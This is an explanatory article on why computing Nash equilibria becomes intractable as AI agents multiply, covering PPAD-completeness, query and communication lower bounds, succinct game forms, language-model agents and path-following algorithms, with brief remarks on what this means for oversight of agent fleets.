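# Why Nash equilibria become intractable to compute when many AI agents interact, and what this means for oversight

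## What a Nash equilibrium is and what it means to compute one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and it became the central concept of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

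Equilibria help predict what a group of agents will do and whether the outcome will last. If a company runs a fleet of AI agents on shared computing capacity, testing each agent alone won't show how the fleet will behave, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium would give the company a candidate prediction, which is a joint pattern of behaviour where no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every game, and there is good evidence that no such method exists.

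Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general even for two agents, if each has many actions. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved this in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* by showing that the problem is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. Adding agents creates further difficulties. For example, the list of payoffs gets longer, and with three or more agents the exact probabilities in an equilibrium can be irrational, so no fraction or finite decimal can express them.

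### Games, mixed strategies and best responses

In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash defined a finite game by a set of agents (he called them players), a finite set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. He assumed that the agents act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, which is a strong assumption for AI agents that exchange messages. Because of this assumption, an equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two agents that change their strategies together might both gain.

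Matching pennies is about the smallest game that needs the full definition. Two agents each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the losing agent would rather have shown the other side. The agents can do better by randomising. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over an agent's actions, and always taking the same action is a special case.

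Suppose the second agent shows heads with probability *q*. The first agent then expects a payoff of *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. If *q* is above one half, heads is its *best response*, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other agent does; if *q* is below one half, tails is. The first agent is indifferent, and so willing to randomise, only when *q* is exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, so the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Goalkeepers and penalty takers face the same game, with left and right in place of heads and tails, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*.

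It helps to have a number for how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. An agent's *unilateral gain* is the most it could add to its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs:

gain of agent *i* = (expected payoff of *i*'s best single action against the others) − (*i*'s current expected payoff)

Trying single actions is enough. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn, and an average cannot beat the best of them. A Nash equilibrium is then a set of strategies at which every agent's unilateral gain is zero. An *ε-approximate equilibrium* is one at which no agent's unilateral gain exceeds ε, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first agent in matching pennies shows heads half the time and the second shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the first earns 0.5 and could earn 0.6 by always showing heads. The second earns 0.5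 whatever it does. The largest gain is 0.1, so this is a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. (The scale matters when comparing results. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, lets payoffs run from −1 to 1, so an ε in his lectures is worth half as much on the scale from 0 to 1.)

An equilibrium can be a bad outcome for every agent involved. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Daskalakis and colleagues use, two agents get 0 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets −5. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get −4. Someone who knows only that a group of agents has reached an equilibrium can therefore conclude that it is stable, but not that the outcome is good.

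### Ten agents and two servers

Suppose ten agents each pick one of two servers. Each agent tries to minimize the number of agents on its server, counting itself.

Suppose the agents split five and five, so each has a cost of 5. An agent that moved would become the sixth on the other server and have a cost of 6. No agent gains by moving, so the split is an equilibrium, regardless of which five agents are on each server. A split of six and four is not an equilibrium, because an agent on the busier server has a cost of 6 and could lower it to 5 by moving.

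Costs here run from 1 to 10, so we divide cost differences by 9 to put them on the payoff scale from 0 to 1. The six-four split is then an ε-approximate equilibrium with ε = 1/9. In a seven-three split, an agent on the busier server could cut its cost from 7 to 4 by switching, so ε rises to 1/3. With all ten agents on one server, ε is 1.

There are 252 ways to divide ten agents five and five, and all are equilibria. Other equilibria involve chance. If every agent flips a fair coin, each expects four and a half of the other nine on either server, so its expected cost is 5.5 wherever it goes and it has no reason to change. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries. The agents in this game are interchangeable, so such an equilibrium is one in which they all use the same strategy, and here that is the coin flip. Ten fair coins produce an exact five-five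 split only about a quarter of the time, so an observer will usually see an uneven split, in which some agent would with hindsight have preferred the other server, even though the strategies are in equilibrium.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. He gave a one-page proof in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and a more elementary one in the 1951 paper. Both rest on fixed-point theorems. The later proof uses Brouwer's theorem, under which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself leaves at least one point where it started. Roughgarden illustrates this with a cup of coffee, in which some point is back in its original place after any amount of stirring.

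To use the theorem, Nash treated each complete set of mixed strategies as a single point in such a region. He then designed a map that moves every point except the equilibria. For each agent and each action, compute how much the agent would gain by switching to that action, and count a loss as zero. Add these gains to the agent's current probabilities, then rescale them so that they sum to 1 again:

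new probability of action *a* = (old probability of *a* + gain from *a*) / (1 + sum of the gains from all actions)

At an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so the point does not move. Only equilibria have this property. Among the actions an agent currently uses, at least one does no better than the agent's average, so its gain is zero. If any of the agent's other actions had a positive gain, the rescaling would lower the probability of the zero-gain action, and the point would move. A point that does not move therefore has no positive gains, which makes it an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a point exists.

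The theorem does not provide a method for finding an equilibrium. Applying the map repeatedly can fail to reach one, even in matching pennies. Suppose the first agent shows heads half the time and the second 60 per cent of the time. The first agent's gain from heads is 0.1, so the map raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. The second agent has nothing to gain and stays at 0.6. The pair is now further from the equilibrium than before, and later steps near the equilibrium keep spiralling outwards.

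Other procedures exist, but Chen and colleagues observe that existence proofs based on fixed-point theorems do not usually lead to efficient algorithms. Nash himself, after solving a simplified three-player poker game in which each hand is a single card, either high or low, remarked that the work grows "rather rapidly" with the complexity of the game. He added that analyzing a much more complex game might only be feasible with approximate methods.

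### What "tractable" means

A crude method works on any finite game, so the issue is how the running time grows. The method lays a fine grid over the possible probabilities, tries every combination and keeps one in which each agent's gain from changing strategy is small enough. For ten agents with two actions each, and probabilities in steps of one hundredth, that makes 101¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁰. At a billion combinations per second the search could take 3,500 years, and each further agent multiplies the time by about a hundred.

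Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts this with exponential growth such as 2ⁿ, and notes that there are rates in between. In *quasi-polynomial time*, one of these, the exponent grows, but only as a power of the logarithm of *n*, as in *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. The general method that Roughgarden describes for finding approximate equilibria of two-agent games runs in quasi-polynomial time. The table gives running times on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

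| Input length *n* | Polynomial: *n*³ steps | Quasi-polynomial: *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps | Exponential: 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 5 hours | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 25 trillion years | over 10²⁸⁴ years |

The distinction hardly matters for small inputs, and at *n* = 10 the exponential method is faster than the quasi-polynomial one. Aaronson also grants that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n* to the power 10,000. He defends the distinction on the empirical ground that polynomial time has matched "fast in practice" often enough for researchers in the field to be comfortable equating the two.

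The input is a description of the game, so "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of that description, which may itself be enormous. Tractability is also a worst-case standard, meaning that a problem counts as tractable only if one method is fast on every input. An intractable problem can therefore have many easy instances, such as the server game.

### Finding, checking and predicting

Computing "the equilibrium" of a group of agents can mean any of three tasks, which differ in difficulty.

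Checking a proposed equilibrium is the easy task. Given a strategy for every agent, the checker computes how much each agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. In the server game this takes ten comparisons. In general, the checker averages each agent's payoffs over the other agents' random choices, once for every action, which takes polynomial time if the full list of payoffs is available. The check is the same wherever the proposal came from. Aaronson compares problems whose solutions are easy to check to jigsaws, where anyone can recognise a finished picture however long it took to assemble.

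Finding an equilibrium means starting from the description of the game alone and producing any one of its equilibria. Because exact probabilities may be irrational, Daskalakis and colleagues ask for an approximation: given all the payoffs and a number ε above zero, produce an ε-approximate equilibrium. (Their definition is slightly stricter than the one above, because every action an agent uses must come within ε of its best action.) They also warn that the task gets harder when the equilibrium must have a particular property. Looking for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or for one in which some agent uses a particular action, is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This is a problem for oversight, because asking whether a group could settle into a pattern where one agent takes a forbidden action is a question of this form.

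An equilibrium predicts what agents will do only if they reach one, and Aaronson notes that when there are several, no general principle determines which will prevail. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that an equilibrium concept has to be efficiently computable to be taken seriously as a prediction. They call it "ludicrous" to expect a group of agents to arrive at an equilibrium that the world's fastest computers could not find in the lifetime of the universe. The argument is strong for AI agents because they are programs. If they reliably reached equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating them would be a fast general method for computing equilibria, and nobody has such a method.

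But even if equilibria are hard to compute in general, agents may settle quickly in the particular game someone cares about. Roughgarden cautions against the converse inference, that agents will find an equilibrium because a fast algorithm can, since the algorithm may look nothing like the way the agents decide. In the server game, an equilibrium is easy to find, but whether the agents reach it can depend on when they move. Suppose they start at six and four, and each moves whenever the other server would have been less crowded, counting itself, given where the others were last time. If they take turns, one agent moves and the group stays at five and five. If they all decide at once, all six leave the busier server, which puts all ten on the other one, and the whole group then moves back and forth for as long as it follows the rule.

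## Writing down the game when there are many agents

Finding an equilibrium and checking one both start from the payoffs, and with many agents the payoffs alone can be too much to write down. The most general record of a game is its *payoff table*, which lists every agent's payoff for every combination of actions. If each of *n* agents has *s* actions, there are *s*ⁿ combinations, and each needs one number per agent:

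size of the payoff table = *n* × *s*ⁿ

The server game has ten agents and two actions, so its table has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 numbers, which fit in a spreadsheet. With five servers instead of two, the same ten agents need 10 × 5¹⁰ = 97,656,250 numbers, which still fit on a laptop. Fifty agents with two servers need 50 × 2⁵⁰, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ numbers. A program that filled in a billion numbers per second would take about 21 months, and each further agent would more than double the work.

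An algorithm's speed is usually measured relative to the size of its input, so when the input is a table this large, even a method that goes through all 2⁵⁰ combinations counts as fast. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, remarks that this makes it difficult to talk about computational complexity for games with many agents. Some researchers therefore study games that have a much shorter description, while others count something other than computing steps, such as the number of payoffs an algorithm has to look up.

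### Short descriptions and what they assume

In the server game, one rule replaces the table of 10,240 numbers, which is that an agent's cost equals the number of agents on its server. A *succinct game* has a short description like this, from which a computer can calculate any single payoff. This kind of description is short because it can't represent every game, so anyone who uses one to model a real group of agents has to check whether it fits the group.

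In a *graphical game*, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of a few neighbours in a network. Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced these games in 2001. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) gives their size as at most about *n* × *s*ᵏ numbers for *n* agents with up to *s* actions each, where *k* is the size of the largest neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. A game with fifty agents, each with two actions and four neighbours, needs 50 × 2⁵ = 1,600 numbers. A fleet in which each agent hands its work to a few others might fit this form. If all the agents also compete for one server, they are all neighbours and the description is as long as the full table.

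In a *polymatrix game*, each pair of agents plays its own two-agent game. An agent takes the same action in all of its games, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from them. Writing down the whole game takes *n*(*n* − 1)*s*² numbers, or 9,800 for fifty agents with two actions each. The server game is polymatrix because each other agent on the same server adds exactly 1 to an agent's cost. If a server slowed down only when three agents used it, the game would not be polymatrix, because the harm a second agent does would depend on whether a third is there.

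*Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) defines an *anonymous game* as one in which an agent's payoff depends on how many others take each action but not on which others do. Describing such a game with *n* agents and two actions takes 2*n*² numbers, or 5,000 for fifty agents. The game is not anonymous if one agent's actions affect payoffs more than the others' do, for example because that agent assigns the others their tasks.

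*Congestion games* are even narrower. Each agent chooses which resources to use, such as servers or network links, and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many agents use it. If every agent picks exactly one resource, we can describe the game by listing each resource's payoff for every possible number of users, which takes 100 numbers for fifty agents and two servers. This works only if crowding hurts all users of a resource equally and the agents care about nothing else.

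| Description | 10 agents, 2 actions | 10 agents, 5 actions | 50 agents, 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | 10,240 | 97,656,250 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Graphical, four neighbours each | 320 | 31,250 | 1,600 |
| Polymatrix | 360 | 2,250 | 9,800 |
| Anonymous | 200 | 35,750 | 5,000 |
| Congestion, one resource each | 20 | 50 | 100 |

### Learning a game by looking up payoffs

Often nobody has a short rule for the payoffs, but a tool such as a simulator can look them up individually. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) studies this situation with a *query model*. In each query, an algorithm submits a combination of actions and receives every agent's payoff for it. The algorithm can use the answers so far to choose the next combination. The model counts only queries and allows unlimited computation between them, so a lower bound on the number of queries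 holds for any computer, however fast.

Some tasks need queries to only a small fraction of the payoff table. A *correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of recommended actions that no agent gains by disobeying. It is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium because the recommendations can depend on one another, as when a traffic light shows red to one driver and green to the other. Hart and Nisan show that a randomised learning procedure finds an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium with an expected number of payoff look-ups of at most 32*ns* ln(2*ns*)/ε². For fifty agents with two actions each and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.7 million look-ups in a table of 5.6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

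This shortcut requires randomness. Hart and Nisan prove that every deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in *n* to find even a very rough correlated equilibrium. The bound also applies to Nash equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated one. But they point out that it is not very informative there, because checking a Nash equilibrium can take as many queries as finding one unless the checker can use randomness and tolerate some error. In their example, the agents play matching pennies in pairs. With fifty agents, the only equilibrium is for all of them to flip fair coins, which makes all 2⁵⁰ combinations equally likely. Changing one agent's payoff in a single combination would stop the coin flips from being an exact equilibrium, and only a query to that combination would reveal the change. A checker that can sample at random and accept a small error needs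 few queries. Hart and Nisan therefore asked whether randomised algorithms could also find approximate Nash equilibria with few queries.

Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that for games with *n* agents, two actions per agent and some fixed ε, any algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ queries on some games, for some constant *c* > 0. With fewer queries, its chance of a correct answer on such a game is exponentially small. His result was for the stricter kind of approximation that Daskalakis and colleagues use. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a slightly weaker bound for ordinary ε-approximate equilibria. Rubinstein then proved the full exponential bound for these, even if a fixed fraction of the agents may play arbitrarily badly. Looking up the whole game takes 2ⁿ queries, so a better algorithm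 can in general only shrink the constant in the exponent.

Nash's argument turns a game into a map. Babichenko's proof works in reverse, starting from a map and building a game whose approximate equilibria reveal the map's approximate fixed points. The map contains a hidden path along the edges of an *n*-dimensional cube, which has 2ⁿ corners, and the only fixed points are at the end of the path. Each query reveals the path in one small area. An algorithm has little to guide it except the path itself, which can be exponentially long.

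Letting an algorithm query the agents' expected payoffs under any joint distribution of actions doesn't help much either. If the answers were perfectly exact, one query would be enough, because the digits of a single number can encode an entire payoff table. But Babichenko shows that the exponential bound applies again once the answers have a fixed margin of error, however small.

All of these query bounds are unconditional. They count missing information, so they don't depend on what computers can do quickly. Results about computing time do depend on conjectures, which can be challenged. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) mention two recent preprints, one by OpenAI and one credited to Anthropic's model Claude, that claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard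 logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Deng and colleagues add that these claims don't directly contradict the version of the conjecture that their own result needs.

These results have two important limits. The first is that the proven constants are tiny. In Babichenko's theorem for two actions, *c* is 1/22,170 and ε is one 14-millionth, so the proven minimum number of queries doubles once for every 22,170 agents and reaches a billion at about 665,000 agents. Babichenko himself calls the constants poor. The theorem is strong evidence about how the number of queries grows, but it gives no useful lower bound for a fleet of fifty agents.

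The other limit is that the bounds are for arbitrary games. Babichenko notes that Goldberg and Roth found an algorithm for succinct games (those with a short description) that uses a number of queries polynomial in the number of agents, the number of actions and the length of the description. The intuition is that a description of *p* bits can specify at most 2ᵖ games, and well-chosen queries can rule out many of them at a time. Computation is still a problem, because their algorithm needs exponential computing time between queries, and Rubinstein showed that finding approximate equilibria of succinct games is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD.

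### When each agent knows only its own payoffs

In the *communication model*, agents that can talk to one another take the place of the outside algorithm. Each agent starts with complete knowledge of its own payoffs and none of the others'. Computation is again unlimited, and only the number of bits the agents exchange is counted. This model is more permissive than the query model, because the agents can answer any query by announcing the relevant payoffs. Lower bounds on communication therefore apply to queries as well, as *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) observes.

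Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, proved that the agents may need to exchange a number of bits exponential in *n* to reach a Nash equilibrium. This holds both for equilibria in which every agent takes a single definite action and for mixed ones. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out that the game used in the proof for mixed equilibria has a solution whose probabilities take exponentially many digits to write down. The proof therefore leaves open whether agents that accept rounded probabilities could manage with fewer bits.

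Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that for some fixed ε and *c* above zero, *n* agents with two actions each may need to exchange 2ᶜⁿ bits to find an ε-approximate equilibrium. The bound holds even if a fraction ε of the agents may do anything and the agents pool their knowledge in two groups, so that only communication between the groups counts.

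In this model, agents need exponential communication to find an approximate equilibrium, but little to state or check one. An approximate equilibrium with a short description always exists. Once every agent has announced its strategy, each can work out from its own payoffs whether it could gain more than ε by changing, and report the answer in one bit.

The bound also limits how fast agents can reach equilibrium by playing repeatedly. Roughgarden uses the term *uncoupled dynamics* for any process in which each agent chooses its next action based on its own payoffs and the actions it has seen others take. With two actions to choose from, each agent reveals only one bit per round, so if the agents need exponentially many bits, they need exponentially many rounds. This limit applies to every such learning rule, but not to agents that know one another's payoffs from the start, or to an operator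 who set all of their objectives and so knows the whole game. The operator still has to compute the equilibrium, and communication doesn't make that easier.

### When the agents are language models

The discussion so far assumes a known list of actions, but a language model has no obvious one. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an action is better understood as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies for every prompt and conversation history. There are astronomically many such policies. Payoffs are also hard to obtain because they often depend on how a long negotiation or collaboration turns out, so evaluating even one combination of strategies takes a lot of computation.

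The common response is to limit the agents to a short list of actions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that restrict the models to a few tones, rhetorical styles or sampling settings. This makes the table finite, but an equilibrium of the restricted game only guarantees that no agent can gain by switching to another action on the list. Suppose the agents in the server game could also postpone their work at a cost of 3. The five-five split, where everyone has a cost of 5, would stop being an equilibrium, and an analyst who had left postponing off the list wouldn't notice.

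Even when each agent has only a few possible instructions, the analyst has to estimate every payoff in the table. Ten agents with two possible instructions each, such as "bargain hard" and "concede early", have 1,024 combinations of instructions and 10,240 payoffs, one per agent for each combination. These payoffs aren't known in advance, so the analyst has to run the ten agents together under each combination. A model's replies vary from run to run, so the analyst has to repeat each combination and average the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that about 2,600 runs of each combination are enough to get all 10,240 averages within 0.05 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. That is about 2.6 million runs in total. If a run takes a minute, they would take five years on one machine or two days on a thousand. With five instructions per agent,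 the total rises to about 43 billion runs, which would take a thousand machines about 80 years.

At this precision, an agent's estimated payoffs from keeping its current strategy and from switching can each be off by up to 0.05, so its estimated gain from switching can be off by up to 0.1. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore guaranteed to be only a 0.1-approximate equilibrium of the real one.

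Structure also reduces the number of runs needed here. If the ten agents are copies of one model with the same goal, only the number of agents following each instruction matters. Five instructions then give 1,001 combinations instead of 9.8 million, and the total falls to about 2.4 million runs. But copies aren't interchangeable if they have different permissions or have read different documents, so the analyst would need to test whether they are interchangeable before relying on the smaller count. The estimates also go out of date, since a new version of the model may carry out the same instruction differently.

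Wang and colleagues avoid both the menu and the simulations. They divide a set of human opinions into groups, such as six political leanings, and for each group they use a separate language model trained to answer like that group. An agent's strategy is a set of weights that determines how much it draws on each model. In their payoff formula for agents that run social media accounts, an agent gains from favouring large groups and loses from mixing groups whose answers conflict or from resembling the other agents. The formula depends on the other agents only through the total weight they give each group, so it stays short for the same reason that anonymous games do. It is simple enough to solve by algebra for an equilibrium in which every group gets some weight. When such an equilibrium exists, it is the only one of its kind, and all the agents choose the same weights.

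They then varied the strength of the three parts and recorded when a group's equilibrium weight fell below 0.05, which they call political exclusion. In groups based on personality traits, exclusion occurred in 4.5 per cent of settings with a small model trained to reason step by step, and in 0.5 per cent with a similar model without that training. In one of their examples, penalising resemblance between agents removed most of the exclusion.

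These findings depend on the formula. The agents in the experiments didn't run any accounts, and the language models were used only to measure how much the groups' answers conflict. Group size stands in for the attention a group would bring, and the strengths of the three parts were chosen rather than measured on a real platform. The game also excludes any agent that posts something no mixture of the group models would produce. The method makes equilibrium analysis of many language models feasible if their payoffs have a convenient form. Finding out whether real agents' payoffs have that form would require running the agents and measuring their payoffs.

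## Searching for an exact equilibrium

An analyst with the full payoff table of a two-agent game can find an exact equilibrium with either of two classical methods. One tests guesses about which actions the agents use, and the other follows a path from an artificial starting point. Both always succeed eventually, but on some games both take exponentially long.

### Guessing which actions the agents use

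The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. In equilibrium, all the actions in an agent's support have the same expected payoff, as in matching pennies, and no other action has a higher one. *Support enumeration* picks a candidate support for each agent, solves for the probabilities that make the expected payoffs within each support equal, and checks whether the result is an equilibrium.

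*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) works through a game in which the first agent chooses A, B or C and the second chooses X or Y. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| B | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| C | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Suppose we guess that the first agent uses B and C and the second uses both its actions. If the second agent takes Y with probability *y*, then B earns 2(1 − *y*) + 5*y* and C earns 6*y*. These are equal when *y* is 2/3. Both actions then earn 4 while A earns only 3, so the first agent has no reason to change. The second agent's payoffs determine the first agent's probabilities in the same way. X and Y earn the same when the first agent takes B with probability 3/5 and C with 2/5. All the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this is an equilibrium.

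The guess that the first agent uses A and C fails because those actions earn the same only when *y* is 1/2, and then each earns 3 while B earns 3.5.

Both agents use the same number of actions in nine of the guesses, and three of those nine give equilibria. One is the equilibrium above. In another, the first agent always plays A and the second always plays X. In the last, the first agent mixes A and B while the second mixes X and Y. Guesses with unequal numbers of actions need checking only if the payoffs contain an exact coincidence, such as an action to which the other agent has two equally good replies.

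The number of guesses grows quickly with the number of actions. If each agent has *n* actions, there are (2*n*)!/(*n*!)² − 1 pairs of equal-sized supports, which is nearly 4ⁿ. That is 184,755 guesses for ten actions, 138 billion for twenty and about 10²⁹ for fifty. At a billion guesses per second, checking them all for fifty actions would take about 3 trillion years. A refinement that von Stengel describes builds the best-response condition into the search and cuts the number to about 2.6ⁿ, but fifty actions would still take about 18,000 years.

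The number of possible guesses also grows with the number of agents. An agent with *s* actions has 2ˢ − 1 possible supports, so *n* agents have (2ˢ − 1)ⁿ combinations. The ten-agent server game has 59,049 combinations, and a fifty-agent version has about 7 × 10²³.

These are worst-case counts, and an analyst who tries small supports first may finish much sooner. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) cites a result by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that two-agent games with random payoffs very probably have an equilibrium with small supports. But real payoffs aren't random, so an analyst can't rely on this.

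### Following a path

Lemke and Howson published a method in 1964 that avoids this guessing. Two agents' strategies form an equilibrium exactly when every action of either agent is unused, a best response, or both. The Lemke–Howson algorithm exempts one action from this rule. It then follows a path, changing the strategies step by step while keeping the rule for all the other actions, until the exempt action satisfies it too.

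The starting point is one at which neither agent uses any action at all. This isn't a real pair of strategies, because the probabilities don't add up to 1, but the rule holds there because every action is unused. In the game above, with B exempt, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. The first agent takes B for certain. The second agent's best response to B is Y.
2. The second agent takes Y for certain. The first agent's best response to Y is C.
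3. The first agent moves probability from B to C until X pays the second agent as much as Y. This happens when B has probability 3/5 and C has 2/5.
4. The second agent moves probability from Y to X until B pays the first agent as much as C. This happens when Y has probability 2/3.

B is now a best response, so the rule holds for every action and the path has reached the equilibrium found earlier. In longer runs, a step can also end when an action's probability falls to zero. That action no longer has to be a best response, so the other agent's strategy can change.

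The path can't loop. Apart from the coincidences mentioned above, each point along it has exactly one step forward and one step back, and returning to an earlier point would require a third. Because there are finitely many points, the path has to stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. For two agents, this proves without a fixed-point theorem that an equilibrium exists.

The equilibrium the algorithm finds depends on which action is exempt. In this game, exempting B or Y leads to the equilibrium above, while exempting A, C or X leads to the one in which the agents take A and X. Von Stengel explains that each equilibrium has a sign, plus or minus, calculated from the payoffs, and that every path joins two points of opposite sign. The third equilibrium has the same sign as the artificial start, so no choice of exempt action leads from that start to it. An analyst who runs the algorithm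 with every possible exempt action can therefore still miss an equilibrium that the agents might reach.

A search can miss many equilibria. Savani and von Stengel give a game with six actions per agent and a single equilibrium. Reordering the rows of the first agent's payoffs, without changing the second agent's payoffs, produces a game with 75 equilibria.

Their main result is a family of games in which the Lemke–Howson path is exponentially long whichever action is exempt. The paths in each game contain copies of paths from smaller games in the family, so their lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers. With six actions per agent, the shortest path has 16 steps and the longest has 88. With fifty actions, the formulas give about 126 million steps for the shortest path and 5.5 quadrillion for the longest. With a hundred actions, the shortest path has 11 quadrillion steps, which would take about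 four months at a billion steps per second.

Support enumeration solves those games easily, however. Their only equilibrium uses every action, so an analyst who begins by guessing full supports finds it immediately. Savani and von Stengel built a second family, in which one agent has *d* actions and the other has 2*d*, in random order. The Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long, and support enumeration needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ guesses on average, or about 70 billion for *d* = 50.

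This result applies only to two methods. Another algorithm might be fast on the same games, and Savani and von Stengel note that someone who knows how they built the games can reach an equilibrium in 2*d* + 1 steps. In 2006 they still thought it conceivable that a fast general method existed. An argument against any such method has to be about the problem itself, and the path can be used to state one.

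### End-of-the-Line and the class PPAD

The Lemke–Howson path has a known start, a simple rule for taking the next step, and an end that must exist but may take very many steps to reach. *End-of-the-Line* is an abstract problem with the same features but nothing specific to games.

The puzzle is about a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ nodes. Given any node, one short program computes its successor and another computes its predecessor. An arrow runs from *v* to *w* only if the first program returns *w* as the successor of *v* and the second returns *v* as the predecessor of *w*. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The node 00…0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other node with exactly one arrow, whether that arrow points in or out.

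With *n* = 3 there are eight nodes, and the programs might describe this graph:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 010 → 111
- 001 → 100 → 001, which is a loop

Node 110 is a solution because it ends the line that starts at 000. Nodes 010 and 111 are also solutions because they are the two ends of a separate line. The nodes on the loop are not solutions because each has an arrow in and an arrow out.

A solution always exists, since the line from 00…0 can't revisit a node or go on forever. Checking a proposed solution takes only a few runs of the two programs. Finding one is easy with eight nodes, because anyone can draw the whole graph. With *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ nodes, even though the programs may fit on a page. Following the line and testing the nodes one by one can both take around 2ⁿ steps.

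For some programs, we can find the end of the line without following it node by node. If each node's successor is the next binary number, for example, the line ends at 11…1. But a fast general method would have to work for every pair of programs, including those with no visible pattern.

*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses this puzzle, End-of-the-Line, to define the class *PPAD*. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class, whose name stands for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". A problem belongs to PPAD if a polynomial-time procedure can turn each instance of it into an End-of-the-Line puzzle and turn any solution of the puzzle back into a solution of the original problem. It is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line can also be turned into it in the same way. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast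 method for every problem in PPAD.

Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-agent game belongs to PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm translates the problem into End-of-the-Line. The points on the algorithm's paths are the nodes, the artificial start is 00…0, and one step of the algorithm computes a neighbour. The signs of the points give the direction of the edges. Savani and von Stengel (2004), in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*, call this a "directed parity argument". The converse translation, from End-of-the-Line to games, is much harder to construct and makes the problem PPAD-complete.

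Any end of a line solves the puzzle, not just the end of the line that starts at 00…0. This matters because finding the particular equilibrium a path-following method would reach can be PSPACE-complete, as results surveyed by Goldberg show. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

### Lines in games with more agents

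With three or more agents, Nash's own map provides the line. The idea is easiest to see in matching pennies, where the possible strategies form a square, with one agent's probability of heads along each axis. A fine grid divides the square into small triangles, and each grid point is coloured red, yellow or black according to the rough direction in which the map moves it. If a small triangle has corners of all three colours, the map moves them in directions that can cancel out, so there is a point nearby that the map barely moves, which is an approximate equilibrium.

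Such a triangle must exist by Sperner's lemma. In the proof, each triangle is a room, and each side with one red end and one yellow end is a door. A room with both a red and a yellow corner has one door if its third corner is black, and two if its third corner is red or yellow. Every other room has none. With suitable colours along the edge of the square, there is exactly one door from the outside. Someone who enters there and keeps walking through new doors must eventually reach a room with no second door, and its corners have all three colours. The rooms are the nodes of an End-of-the-Line puzzle.

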